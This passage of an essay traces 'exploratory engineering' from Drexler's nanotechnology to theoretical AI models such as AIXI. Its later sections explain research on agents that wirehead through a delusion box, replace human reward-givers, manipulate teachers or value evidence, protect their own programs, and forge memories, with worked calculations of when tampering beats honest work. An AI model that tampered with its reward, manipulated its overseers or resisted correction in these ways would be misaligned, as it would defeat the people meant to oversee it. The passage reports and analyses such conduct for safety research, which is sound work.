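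Muehlhauser and Hibbard were not entirely wrong, because Drexler did help to make "nanotechnology" a word that attracted money. By his own account, researchers who already worked on coatings, particles and transistors found that interest in their work multiplied when they started to use it. Smalley even told him that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology, and Smalley became a leading advocate of a national research programme. (He had discovered fullerenes in 1985, so the book had nothing to do with that.)

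So Drexler's popular book probably helped create the enthusiasm that led to the initiative. There is no good evidence that the calculations in *Nanosystems* did, and the officials who ran the programme kept away from the machines those calculations describe. This makes the initiative a poor example of exploratory engineering guiding research spending.

### Why the work had low standing

Drexler blamed scientists' rejection of his idea on a misunderstanding. In his account, the public had turned his early idea of replicating assemblers into "grey goo", swarms of tiny robots that would consume the world. Scientists who wanted money for better coatings couldn't deliver the miracles people expected or calm their fears, so they found it convenient to call the whole idea nonsense. Smalley's last letter supports this account. He had read essays in which schoolchildren worried about self-replicating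 robots, and he ended a discussion of chemistry by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

McCray offers a broader explanation. He calls Drexler a "visioneer", his word for people who combine a grand vision of the future with detailed engineering studies. Visioneers mostly worked outside the grants and peer review that support other scientists. Drexler did no laboratory research, and his ideas reached the public through magazines before most chemists had looked at them. His supporters were often programmers and software entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley, who liked the idea of controlling atoms as they controlled bits. The Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems* the best computer science book of 1992, although most of it is about physics, chemistry and machinery.

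The sociologist Cyrus Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, sees a further reason in how the disciplines treat time. Physicists and chemists work with the materials and instruments they have, while Drexler worked with things that would exist only later. He treated the ribosome, which is more than three billion years old, as proof that such things were possible. Scientists who wanted nanotechnology to be a respectable field with steady funding had to separate it from this futurist past, and Mody describes them as taking part in Drexler's "ritual expulsion". He also noticed that journals in the field were still full of nanoscale gears, motors and shovels, and that even Drexler's critics took cells as a model for what engineers might build.

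None of this shows whether the factory would work, since scientists can reject both sound and unsound ideas for bad reasons. But the proposals' low standing did affect the quality of the evidence. Many scientists thought them too vague to be worth criticising, as Jones observed, while Drexler's followers took the lack of detailed criticism as a sign that he was right. Drexler told Smalley in 2003 that the analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but Moriarty believed that he and Jones were among a rather small minority of physicists who had made the effort to read it.

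## How the definition was loosened for theoretical models of AI

Drexler was already thinking about AI while he worked on *Nanosystems*. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave in London, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write up the ideas, but he did so only shortly before the talk. By then, other people had applied his term "exploratory engineering" to AI.

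### From molecules to agents

In October 2014 Drexler was an academic visitor at the Oxford Martin School's programme on the impacts of future technology (Coefficient Giving, *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor*, 2014). He was also a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (GovAI, *Eric Drexler*). The institute was well known for its work on the risks of advanced AI, so these posts put him among people who might find his method useful. But the term could have spread without personal contact, since Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite his 1991 essay and *Nanosystems*.

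Most posts that LessWrong users have filed under exploratory engineering are about physical technology, such as space habitats, legged robots and hydrogen-filled transport tubes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) extended the idea to mathematical agents. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it decided early that year to focus on technical research instead of splitting its effort between research and public outreach. Muehlhauser ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

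Much of the mathematics that interested MIRI was about agents that nobody could build, so computer scientists could reasonably ask what the point was. Calling this work "exploratory engineering" was one way to answer them, and it had some respectable precedents. In August, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced that Muehlhauser and Hibbard's article would appear in the September issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The article was an opinion piece a few pages long.

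### The gap in testing and proof

Muehlhauser and Hibbard began with the case of Knight Capital, an American firm whose automated trading programs lost it $440 million before tax on 1 August 2012. The firm had to raise $400 million quickly to avoid bankruptcy. Muehlhauser and Hibbard used the case against the common view that AI systems can't do much harm because they will only ever be tools. The programs were tools, but they made millions of decisions that nobody checked.

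The two main ways engineers could make such systems safe were testing and formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. A railway engineer might prove, for example, that the signalling software never shows green to two trains on the same stretch of track. Muehlhauser and Hibbard thought both methods were powerful but gave engineers little foresight, because they can be applied "only to particular extant systems".

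This claim is too strong for formal methods, since chip designers often verify a design before anyone makes the chip. But verification still requires a particular design, and in 2014 nobody had one for a highly capable general AI.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed adding a third approach, in which researchers would use only the mathematical structure of broad classes of future agents to deduce how they would behave. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise reward, is one such structure. A theorem about all reward-maximising agents would hold regardless of who wrote the agent or what hardware it ran on.

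Applying the term "exploratory engineering" to theoretical models of AI stretched Drexler's definition, as the authors admitted, but they kept his justification. They quoted his remark in *Nanosystems* that such studies can reveal unexpected rewards from pursuing particular lines of research, and argued that their models did this for AI safety.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Their main model was AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's weighted mixture of possible worlds. AIXI is a proposal for how an agent should act if it starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and has unlimited computing power.

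The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI then works in four steps:

1. **Environments as programs.** The agent treats every possible environment as a computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards.
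2. **Weights.** A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a precise form of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and it comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.
3. **Updating.** The agent drops every program that would have produced something other than what it has seen. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.
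4. **Choice.** The agent considers every sequence of actions and responses until the end of its life, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compresses all this into one line. It is easier to read in two parts:

*a<sub>k</sub>* = arg max<sub>*a<sub>k</sub>*</sub> ∑<sub>*o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>*</sub> … max<sub>*a<sub>m</sub>*</sub> ∑<sub>*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*</sub> [*r<sub>k</sub>* + … + *r<sub>m</sub>*] × *W*

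*W* = ∑ 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, summed over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a<sub>m</sub>*) = *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub>…*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k*, *m* | The current cycle and the last cycle of the agent's life |
| *a*, *o*, *r* | An action, an observation and a reward; the small letter gives the cycle |
| *q* | A program that might be the environment |
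| *U* | A universal Turing machine, which runs *q* on the agent's actions |
| ℓ(*q*) | The length of *q* in bits |
| *W* | The total weight of the programs that would produce this exact history |
| max, arg max | The largest value available, and the action that gives it |
| ∑ | A sum over all the possibilities named beneath it or beside it |

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it has to choose the next. Suppose a machine has two levers, and two programs fit everything the agent has seen so far. Under both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 1. The right lever always gives 0 under the first program, which is 10 bits long, and 4 under the second, which is 12 bits long. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%. A 9-bit program would have outweighed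 both, but the agent has dropped it because it predicted an earlier reward wrongly.

With one pull left, the right lever is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, so the agent takes the certain 1 from the left. With two pulls left, the calculation changes:

left both times: 1 + 1 = 2

right first: 0.2 × (4 + 4) + 0.8 × (0 + 1) = 2.4

If the agent tries the right lever first, it will know which program is true before its second pull and can then choose the better lever. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains that AIXI explores when it expects the information to bring enough extra reward later, and stops once it is certain enough. Hutter therefore did not have to add an instruction to be curious.

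AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted as above. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an example in which one first action leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In a second environment, the outcomes of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of doing well.

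Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually learn to act optimally in any computable environment. This is false in general, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts, because some choices of *U* give starting weights so misleading that the agent never learns to act optimally.

### The two senses compared

AIXI and a molecular factory are both things that nobody has built, and in both cases the researcher wants knowledge rather than a product. Otherwise they have little in common:

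| | Drexler's sense | Extended sense |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A physical device | A class of agents defined by equations |
| Governing constraint | Established physical law | The agents' definition, and the requirement that a finite computation can produce their behaviour |
| What is dropped | The need for present tools to be able to make the device | That need, and also the expectation of a useful design |
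| Kind of result | A cautious estimate of what the device could do | A proof of how the agents would behave |
| Use | Learning what future technology could achieve | Finding safety problems, and research that might solve them, in advance |

The biggest change is in the kind of result. Drexler wanted to show that a device could work, which takes only one sound design. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to show how a whole class of agents would behave, and a single example does very little to prove that.

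This affects how freely a researcher can choose what to study. Drexler could pick stiff, slow machines because they were easy to analyse, and at worst he would underestimate what better designs could do. A safety researcher who picks an agent for the same reason lacks that protection, because the companies that build AI systems will choose designs that perform well, and the theorem may not cover them.

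The margin of safety has no obvious equivalent either. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will still stand if a cable turns out 10% weaker than planned, but a theorem about agents that maximise reward perfectly may not cover an agent that does only 90% as well.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard made the two senses look closer than they are when they wrote that exploratory engineering studies the "ultimate limits" of devices that nobody has yet engineered. Feynman came close to this when he counted the atoms in a dot, but Drexler's results are mostly lower bounds, which a better design could beat. The phrase describes AIXI much better. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to set an upper bound on machine intelligence, and call it the best-understood formal limit of that kind. They add that there is still a large gap between the theory and practical AI, and compare it to the gap between thermodynamics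 and knowing how to build a modern engine.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard conceded that some experts saw no path from AIXI to human-level AI. They defended using this impractical model on the grounds that no earlier model of general intelligent behaviour had been specified so completely, and that people could therefore prove things about it instead of relying on intuition. This is their best argument for the method, because intuitions about such agents differ. Hutter guessed in 2003 that AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward signal, just as most people avoid hard drugs. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed several kinds of AIXI-like agent and concluded that some would tamper with their reward signals and others would not.

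### Lampson's confinement problem

As a precedent, Muehlhauser and Hibbard cited a three-page note in the same magazine, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a company that uses another firm's payroll program on its own salary records. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but has to let it see the salaries. Lampson asked how the customer could stop it from passing them on to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, such a leak usually leaves no evidence.

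Some leaks are obvious, such as copying the data into a file that the owner can read. Others are much harder to spot. For example, if the owner gets a copy of the bill, the program can encode a few bits of data in the amount it charges.

A program can even leak data through a file that it is only allowed to read. Many systems stop one program from opening a file while another is using it. The payroll program holds the file open to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. A second program, which belongs to the owner, tries to open the same file and records a 1 if it gets an error or a 0 if it doesn't. Two more files let the programs signal that a bit is ready and that it has arrived. The payroll program can then send any message, one bit at a time, without writing to any of the files.

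The payroll program can also signal the owner's program by varying its load on the computer, which causes changes in speed that the owner's program can detect. Lampson called routes like this, which nobody intended for communication, "covert channels".

Complete isolation would stop every leak, but a program that can't call the operating system is of little use. So Lampson proposed that any program the confined one calls must be trusted or also confined. He also proposed that the customer, not the program, should determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and that the operating system should enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where this would be too inefficient, he suggested limiting how much data could leak.

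Lampson described a problem and some principles for dealing with it, but offered no product. Security researchers took up the problem, and twenty years later the US government's computer security centre published a manual, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993). Muehlhauser and Hibbard hoped that studying AIXI-like agents would similarly reveal problems early enough for people to work on them.

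Lampson showed that people can find a serious problem by reasoning about programs in general. But his examples came from the shared computers of his day, so a programmer could have tried them. He also justified his rules informally and doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His note is therefore weaker evidence that proofs about agents nobody could run will expose real problems.

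### Finite, but physically impossible

Muehlhauser and Hibbard did limit the extended sense by excluding the original AIXI, which they called "uncomputable and therefore not a subject of exploratory engineering". To apply Hutter's formula exactly, the agent would have to know which programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever without doing so. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell them apart.

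Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, instead thought an ideal agent should at least be "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep improving its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has. Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but they proved that the standard version with an unlimited future is not. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and detecting a tie can be harder than choosing between them. They also showed that a slightly relaxed version, which accepts any action close enough to the best, can be limit computable.

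Muehlhauser and Hibbard's rule is stricter because it allows only variants that a computer could finish calculating. They assumed environments with a finite amount of information, and wrote that the results they described don't need infinite computation.

However, a finite calculation may still be physically impossible. The best-known finite variant is AIXI*tl*, which Hutter designed to match or beat any agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps per decision. (The agents must also be able to justify their choices in a certain way.) Hutter describes how it works:

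1. Before its first decision, the agent goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length. It keeps the programs that provably never overstate how much reward they will earn.
2. In each cycle it runs all the programs it has kept that are short enough, and stops any that take too long. Each one proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

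There are about 2*<sup>l</sup>* programs of *l* bits, so each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2*<sup>l</sup>* steps. The search for proofs takes even longer. Hutter compared the idea to typing monkeys, one of whom eventually writes Shakespeare, and thought a direct version would work at best in toy environments.

Physics limits how many computational steps anyone can take. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd started from a theorem in quantum mechanics that a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. He estimated the energy of all the matter close enough for its light to have reached us since the Big Bang, then multiplied the corresponding rate by the age of the universe to get about 10<sup>120</sup> operations. For comparison, he estimated that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed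 no more than around 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard did not compare Hutter's formula with Lloyd's limit, but the comparison is simple. Suppose, very generously, that each program takes only one step:

| Longest program | Equivalent text | Steps for one decision | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 bits | 13 characters | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> | All computers up to about 2001 |
| 399 bits | 50 characters | 10<sup>120</sup> | The observable universe so far |
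| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 10<sup>301</sup> | 10<sup>181</sup> such universes |

A program of 1,000 bits is about as long as a short sentence, and hardly any useful software is that small. Better hardware would not make it feasible to search all programs of that length. A quantum computer could in principle do it in roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs, but that is still about 10<sup>150</sup> steps.

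AIXI*tl* with programs of useful length breaks Drexler's rules more seriously than a molecular factory does, because physical law does not allow anyone to run it. Physical law may allow the factory, though nobody can make it. "Finite" is a much weaker condition than "physically possible", so it admits designs that Drexler's standard would exclude.

Some AIXI-like agents do run. One that Hutter describes, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the search through all programs with a method from data compression, and samples possible futures instead of examining every one. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. But since people have already built it, it isn't exploratory engineering in Drexler's sense either. Muehlhauser and Hibbard did not specify any AIXI-like agent that physical law allows but nobody can yet build.

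They can reasonably reply that their results may not depend on exhaustive search. If an agent seizes control of its reward signal to get more reward, it does so because of its goal rather than its way of calculating, so any agent with the same goal would have the same reason to do it. Hutter made a similar point about agents rewarded by people. He thought a sufficiently intelligent one might manipulate or threaten its teachers, and that this problem was not specific to AIXI.

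The reply is plausible, but it adds the premise that a physically possible agent would find the action that earns the most reward. A proof about an exhaustive searcher only identifies that action. In the lever example, an agent that could only consider programs of up to 11 bits would never try the right lever, because the one program that makes it worth trying is 12 bits long. A theorem that covered agents with limited search would avoid the problem and bring the extended sense much closer to Drexler's.

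### A name that didn't last

MIRI considered using the term more widely. In *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, it asked LessWrong readers to help name a "forum for doing exploratory engineering research in AI". The first four suggestions all contained the word "exploratory", and one of them was "Forum for Exploratory Engineering in AI".

A mathematician replied that the word "engineering" would make them assume the forum was about something else. Another reader thought that only people who had read Muehlhauser and Hibbard's paper would see why "exploratory" suited this research better than any other work on AI. Readers also argued about AIXI. One thought it made sense to start with unlimited computing power because that case was easier. Another answered that the best existing AI systems were not cut-down versions of systems with unlimited computing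 power.

MIRI launched the site as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in March 2015 (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). The AI Alignment Forum replaced it three years later (EA Forum, *AI Alignment Forum*).

The research itself has continued. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that pursue goals other than reward, partly because this may matter for AI safety. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) analyses an AIXI-style agent that hands control to a mentor when it expects a bad outcome.

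## What the analysis of hypothetical AI agents showed

Muehlhauser and Hibbard cited a few papers from 2011 and 2012 in support of the extended sense. These papers keep Hutter's basic set-up, in which an agent and its environment take turns, but give the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to any history of actions and observations. Hutter's own agent, AIXI, is the case in which that number is just the latest reward. AIXI stands outside its world, so it cannot intercept its own inputs, and nothing can alter its program or memory. No real machine is so well protected, and the papers analyze agents that lack parts of that protection.

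### An agent that can rewrite what it observes

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, placed a "delusion box" between the agent and its world. The box is a small program that converts each observation from the world into the one the agent receives. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite the program at every step as part of its action. The box represents any way a real machine might interfere with its sensors or with the hardware that issues its rewards.

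They gave the box to four agents with different aims:

| Agent | What it maximises | Keeps using the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | Total reward up to a fixed horizon | Yes | The box can report the top reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, as judged by its observations | Yes | The box can produce the right observations sooner than work can |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | The box can make every observation predictable |
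| Knowledge-seeking | The possible worlds it will have ruled out by a future date | No | Observations it has written itself rule out very little |

The argument for the reward-maximiser compares two averages. Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Honest work is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that it would earn the full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is better once

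*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.6, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If the box can show it the goal after one step and actually reaching the goal would take ten, the agent will use the box if the probability that it exists is above 1 in 512.

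Muehlhauser and Hibbard called this behaviour "wireheading", after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuitry, even instead of eating. They wrote that such agents behave like drug addicts. Ring and Orseau were more careful about the comparison. The reward-maximiser replaces only its reward signal, so it can still see the world and reason about it as well as before. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves, which is closer to what drugs do to people.

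Genewein and colleagues measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments. In an environment with a delusion box, an agent that sets its own reward to the maximum gets a perfect score, so it fails only by the standard of its designers, who wanted the work done.

Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" with "arguments", and admitted that not all of the arguments were proofs. The arguments depend mostly on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the agent has already explored enough to be sufficiently sure that the box exists. Orseau had shown in 2010 that AIXI stops exploring in some environments. An agent that stops too early may never discover the box, so the result describes what a well-informed reward-maximiser would do.

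### How far ahead the agent has to look

A small case, with illustrative numbers, shows when altering the input pays. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step. Altering the input takes one step, which earns nothing, and every later step then earns 1. Over a horizon of *m* steps the totals are:

honest work: 0.6*m*

altering the input: *m* − 1

Altering the input yields more total reward than doing the work when the agent's horizon, *m*, is longer than 2.5 steps. An agent that looks two steps ahead will do the work, for a reward of 1.2 instead of 1. An agent that looks three steps ahead will alter its input, for a reward of 2 instead of 1.8. If the alteration took 100 steps without reward, the horizon would have to be longer than 250 steps for the agent to choose it.

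Doubt about whether the attempt will succeed makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p*, and that after a failure the agent goes back to work, having lost a single step. Trying is worthwhile when *m* is greater than 1 + 1.5/*p*:

| Chance of success | Shortest horizon at which trying wins |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 steps |
| 10% | 17 steps |
| 1% | 152 steps |

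If somebody instead catches the failed attempt and switches the agent off, the agent earns nothing more. Tampering is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%, however long the agent's horizon. A designer can therefore discourage tampering by making it risky, but only while the agent expects to be caught if it fails.

### Agents that protect themselves

In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. They defined a "survival agent", which scores 1 whenever its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. A reward-maximiser with a delusion box can earn 1 at every step as long as its program is unchanged, so the two agents have the same best policy. They argued this in detail only for a special case, in which the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report zero.

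In 2016, Martin, Everitt and Hutter narrowed this conclusion by showing that the drive to survive depends on the scale of the rewards, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* recounts. If death counts as zero and every available reward is negative, the agent does best to die as soon as it can.

Ring and Orseau thought that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI, because it alone behaved as intended, but this conclusion needed a larger correction. Their version seeks out whatever it finds least probable. In a world with real randomness, it can keep getting improbable observations from a source of noise forever without learning anything. In a simulated grid with one tile that produced random observations, agents of this type got stuck on the noise and failed to explore the rest. A later agent, which values only changes in its own beliefs,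 ignored the tile. The 2011 agent therefore resists the delusion box but can get stuck on a simpler distraction, and neither agent has any reason to do useful work for people.

### Control of the source of reward

Dewey (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Learning What to Value* without using a delusion box. His agent maximises reward in an environment that it can change, and that environment includes the source of the reward, such as a person who presses a button when a task is done. The agent scores plans only by their reward, so a plan that produces more reward gets a higher score whether or not it includes the task.

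Such an agent will look for the parts of its environment that generate its rewards and modify them. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard's example, an agent that depends on human users will try to replace them with a mechanism that rewards it more reliably. The worked case above applies, with 0.6 as the average reward from the users and 1 as the reward from the mechanism. The argument assumes that the agent has such a mechanism within reach and understands its surroundings well enough to know this.

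Designers might instead write a utility function that scores the outcomes they want. Dewey pointed out that nobody can prove anything about the behaviour of all agents that maximise a utility function, because every agent maximises some utility function. For any agent, there is a function that gives a history a score of 1 if each action in it is what that agent would have done, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this function by behaving as it does. This is awkward for the extended sense of exploratory engineering, since Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted conclusions about broad classes of agents and the broadest class has no characteristic behaviour. Researchers can prove theorems about these agents only if they specify what the utility function contains.

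### Learning what to value

Dewey proposed an agent that starts out unsure which utility function is the right one. This "value learner" keeps a set of candidates and rates an action *a* by

value of *a* = ∑<sub>*h*</sub> *P*<sub>1</sub>(*h* | past, *a*) × ∑<sub>*U*</sub> *P*<sub>2</sub>(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

Here *h* is a complete possible history, including the future, and *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that *h* occurs if the agent takes the action. *U* is one of the candidate utility functions, and *P*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that *U* is the right one, given everything that happens in *h*.

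The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Suppose the drone assigns a 70% probability to the workplace being right, and a correct delivery scores 1. Flying straight to the workplace is then worth 0.7. Asking first lowers the score by 0.1 but guarantees the right choice, so that plan is worth 0.9. The drone therefore asks, though nobody programmed it to ask questions. It also has no general reason to fake a delivery, because the history includes its own actions and a candidate function can give a faked delivery a low score.

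The result now depends on *P*<sub>2</sub>, which Dewey's formula takes as given. The owner's words, his past orders and his expression at the door may suggest different answers, and a designer has to decide how much each should count. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged this, writing that value learners can satisfy unknown preferences as long as the designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about those preferences".

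In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares examined one natural source of evidence, examples that people have labelled, and found several open problems. A basic one is that many rules fit the same labels. If every situation labelled "good" contains people who are healthy, free and smiling, the labels do not show which of these mattered.

A value learner may also be able to influence the evidence. Suppose deliveries to the owner's home always succeed but half of those to his workplace fail. Without manipulation, delivering to his home is then worth 0.3 and delivering to his workplace 0.35. If the drone can get him to say "home" by asking a leading question, and his answer counts as ordinary evidence under *P*<sub>2</sub>, that plan is worth nearly 1. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that manipulate how they acquire values. He found that the problem can be solved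 completely for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, if the design meets certain requirements. In the drone's case, *P*<sub>2</sub> would have to discount an answer that the drone had produced. But Armstrong added that nobody yet knew of a general agent with the necessary features.

Dewey's proposal therefore removed the fixed reward signal as a target, but it raised a question that mathematics alone cannot answer. It illustrates what Muehlhauser and Hibbard meant by finding a direction for research, though it falls short of a solution.

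### Utility over a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts from how people avoid deluding themselves. Hibbard's example is his own dogs. As he wrote, he could neither see nor hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He cared about the dogs themselves, as his mental model of the world represented them, and not about what he could see or hear. A film on television would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

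His agent works out its utility in two steps. It first infers the most probable model of its environment, *q*, from its history *h*. It then scores the state of the world according to that model, averaging over whatever it does not know:

*u*(*h*) = ∑<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u<sub>q</sub>*(*h*, *z*)

where *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states. Muehlhauser and Hibbard reduced the remedy to three conditions. The agent must have some advance knowledge of an environment that is stochastic (partly random), it must use a utility function instead of a reward, and the utility function must refer to the agent's model of the environment.

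One of Hibbard's two examples has a switch that the agent can observe directly. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time its last action correctly predicted the position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth:

(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

If the agent leaves its delusion box on, it can only guess, and its average score falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. If Hibbard had scored the agent on the position it *observed*, it could have used the box to make its observations match its guesses and earned a perfect score of 1.

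The randomness is essential because in a fully predictable world, the agent could learn the rules once and then stop looking, so it would have no reason to avoid the box. In Hibbard's other example, the world follows a repeating pattern with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. After 69 steps, the chance that no slip has occurred is only about 50%, so an agent that needs to know the state of the world has to keep checking.

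The remedy depends most on the model. The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so they describe what they care about and leave the agent to find it. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to match "John Smith" and "healthy" to parts of the model it learns, and if nothing fits, it fails or keeps searching. The match may also change later. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard explained that such a function must depend on the agent's whole history because the model does.

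A wrong match would be worse than none. If the agent's model treated "healthy" as an entry in the hospital's records, changing the entry would raise the agent's utility. The agent would then have a reason to falsify the records, which is a form of wireheading even though its own sensors would still work correctly.

Hibbard accepted that his method needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replied that agents with bad models would have simpler and more serious problems. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply holds for gross errors, which soon become obvious. But a model that confuses health with health records may predict everything the agent has seen, and the confusion may matter only once the agent can edit the records.

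Hibbard stated that he had shown the method to work in two examples but had not proved that it works for any broad class of agents. He did give a general proof that an agent able to rewrite its own utility function would not do so, because it would judge the new function by its current one. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain. It also covers reward-maximisers, but does little to make them safe, since they can increase their reward by changing their input.

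### Memories that the environment can change

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, let the environment alter the agent's memory but not its program. The agent chooses each action based on the current contents of its memory, which at first it takes to be its true history.

An agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the actions on record. The environment can evade this check by letting the agent act for a while, deleting the last few steps, changing the last remaining observation, and letting the agent continue. Every action left on record is one the agent would have chosen. A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argued that the environment could still deceive reward-maximising and prediction-seeking agents any number of times, because their behaviour can become predictable enough to forge. They thought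 it could deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only a limited number of times.

Their most striking result concerns an environment that works like this:

1. On the first two steps it pays nothing, and each time it sets the agent's memory to the same fixed state.
2. It notes which action the agent takes on the second step.
3. From then on, it pays nothing and restores the fixed memory whenever the agent repeats that action. Any other action earns a reward of 1.

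A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory is the same. It therefore repeats the noted action for ever and earns nothing, even with unlimited computing power. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin earns an average of one half. With *n* equally likely actions, the average is 1 − 1/*n*. (The printed proof gives 1/*n*, which is the same for two actions but wrong for more. With ten actions the random agent averages 0.9, not 0.1.)

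Orseau and Ring compared this to games in which a player has to randomise because an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. The result holds only if the environment controls everything the agent bases its decision on. A deterministic agent with a step counter that the environment could not alter would vary its actions and escape. For the same reason, the random agent needs a source of randomness outside its memory. Most software generates "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a stored starting value, so if the environment restored that value along with everything else, the agent would make the same choice every time.

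### Later proofs about reward control

Researchers have since turned several of these arguments into theorems. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter did so for self-modification in 2016, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises. Self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent judges possible futures by its current utility function. Hibbard had defined his agent this way, so his conclusion was correct for that type of agent, but it does not hold for two others. Self-modification is dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future by whatever utility function it would have by then. An "ignorant" agent, which does not take the effects of self-modification into account, may change itself out of indifference.

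Everitt and other colleagues later used causal influence diagrams, which map how an agent's decisions affect its rewards. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a survey and study of wireheading, they distinguished two kinds of tampering, changing the reward function and changing the information that goes into it. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no reason to rewrite the function but may still feed it false information, so a remedy for the first kind may not prevent the second. Hibbard's proof covers the first kind, and the delusion box is an example of the second.

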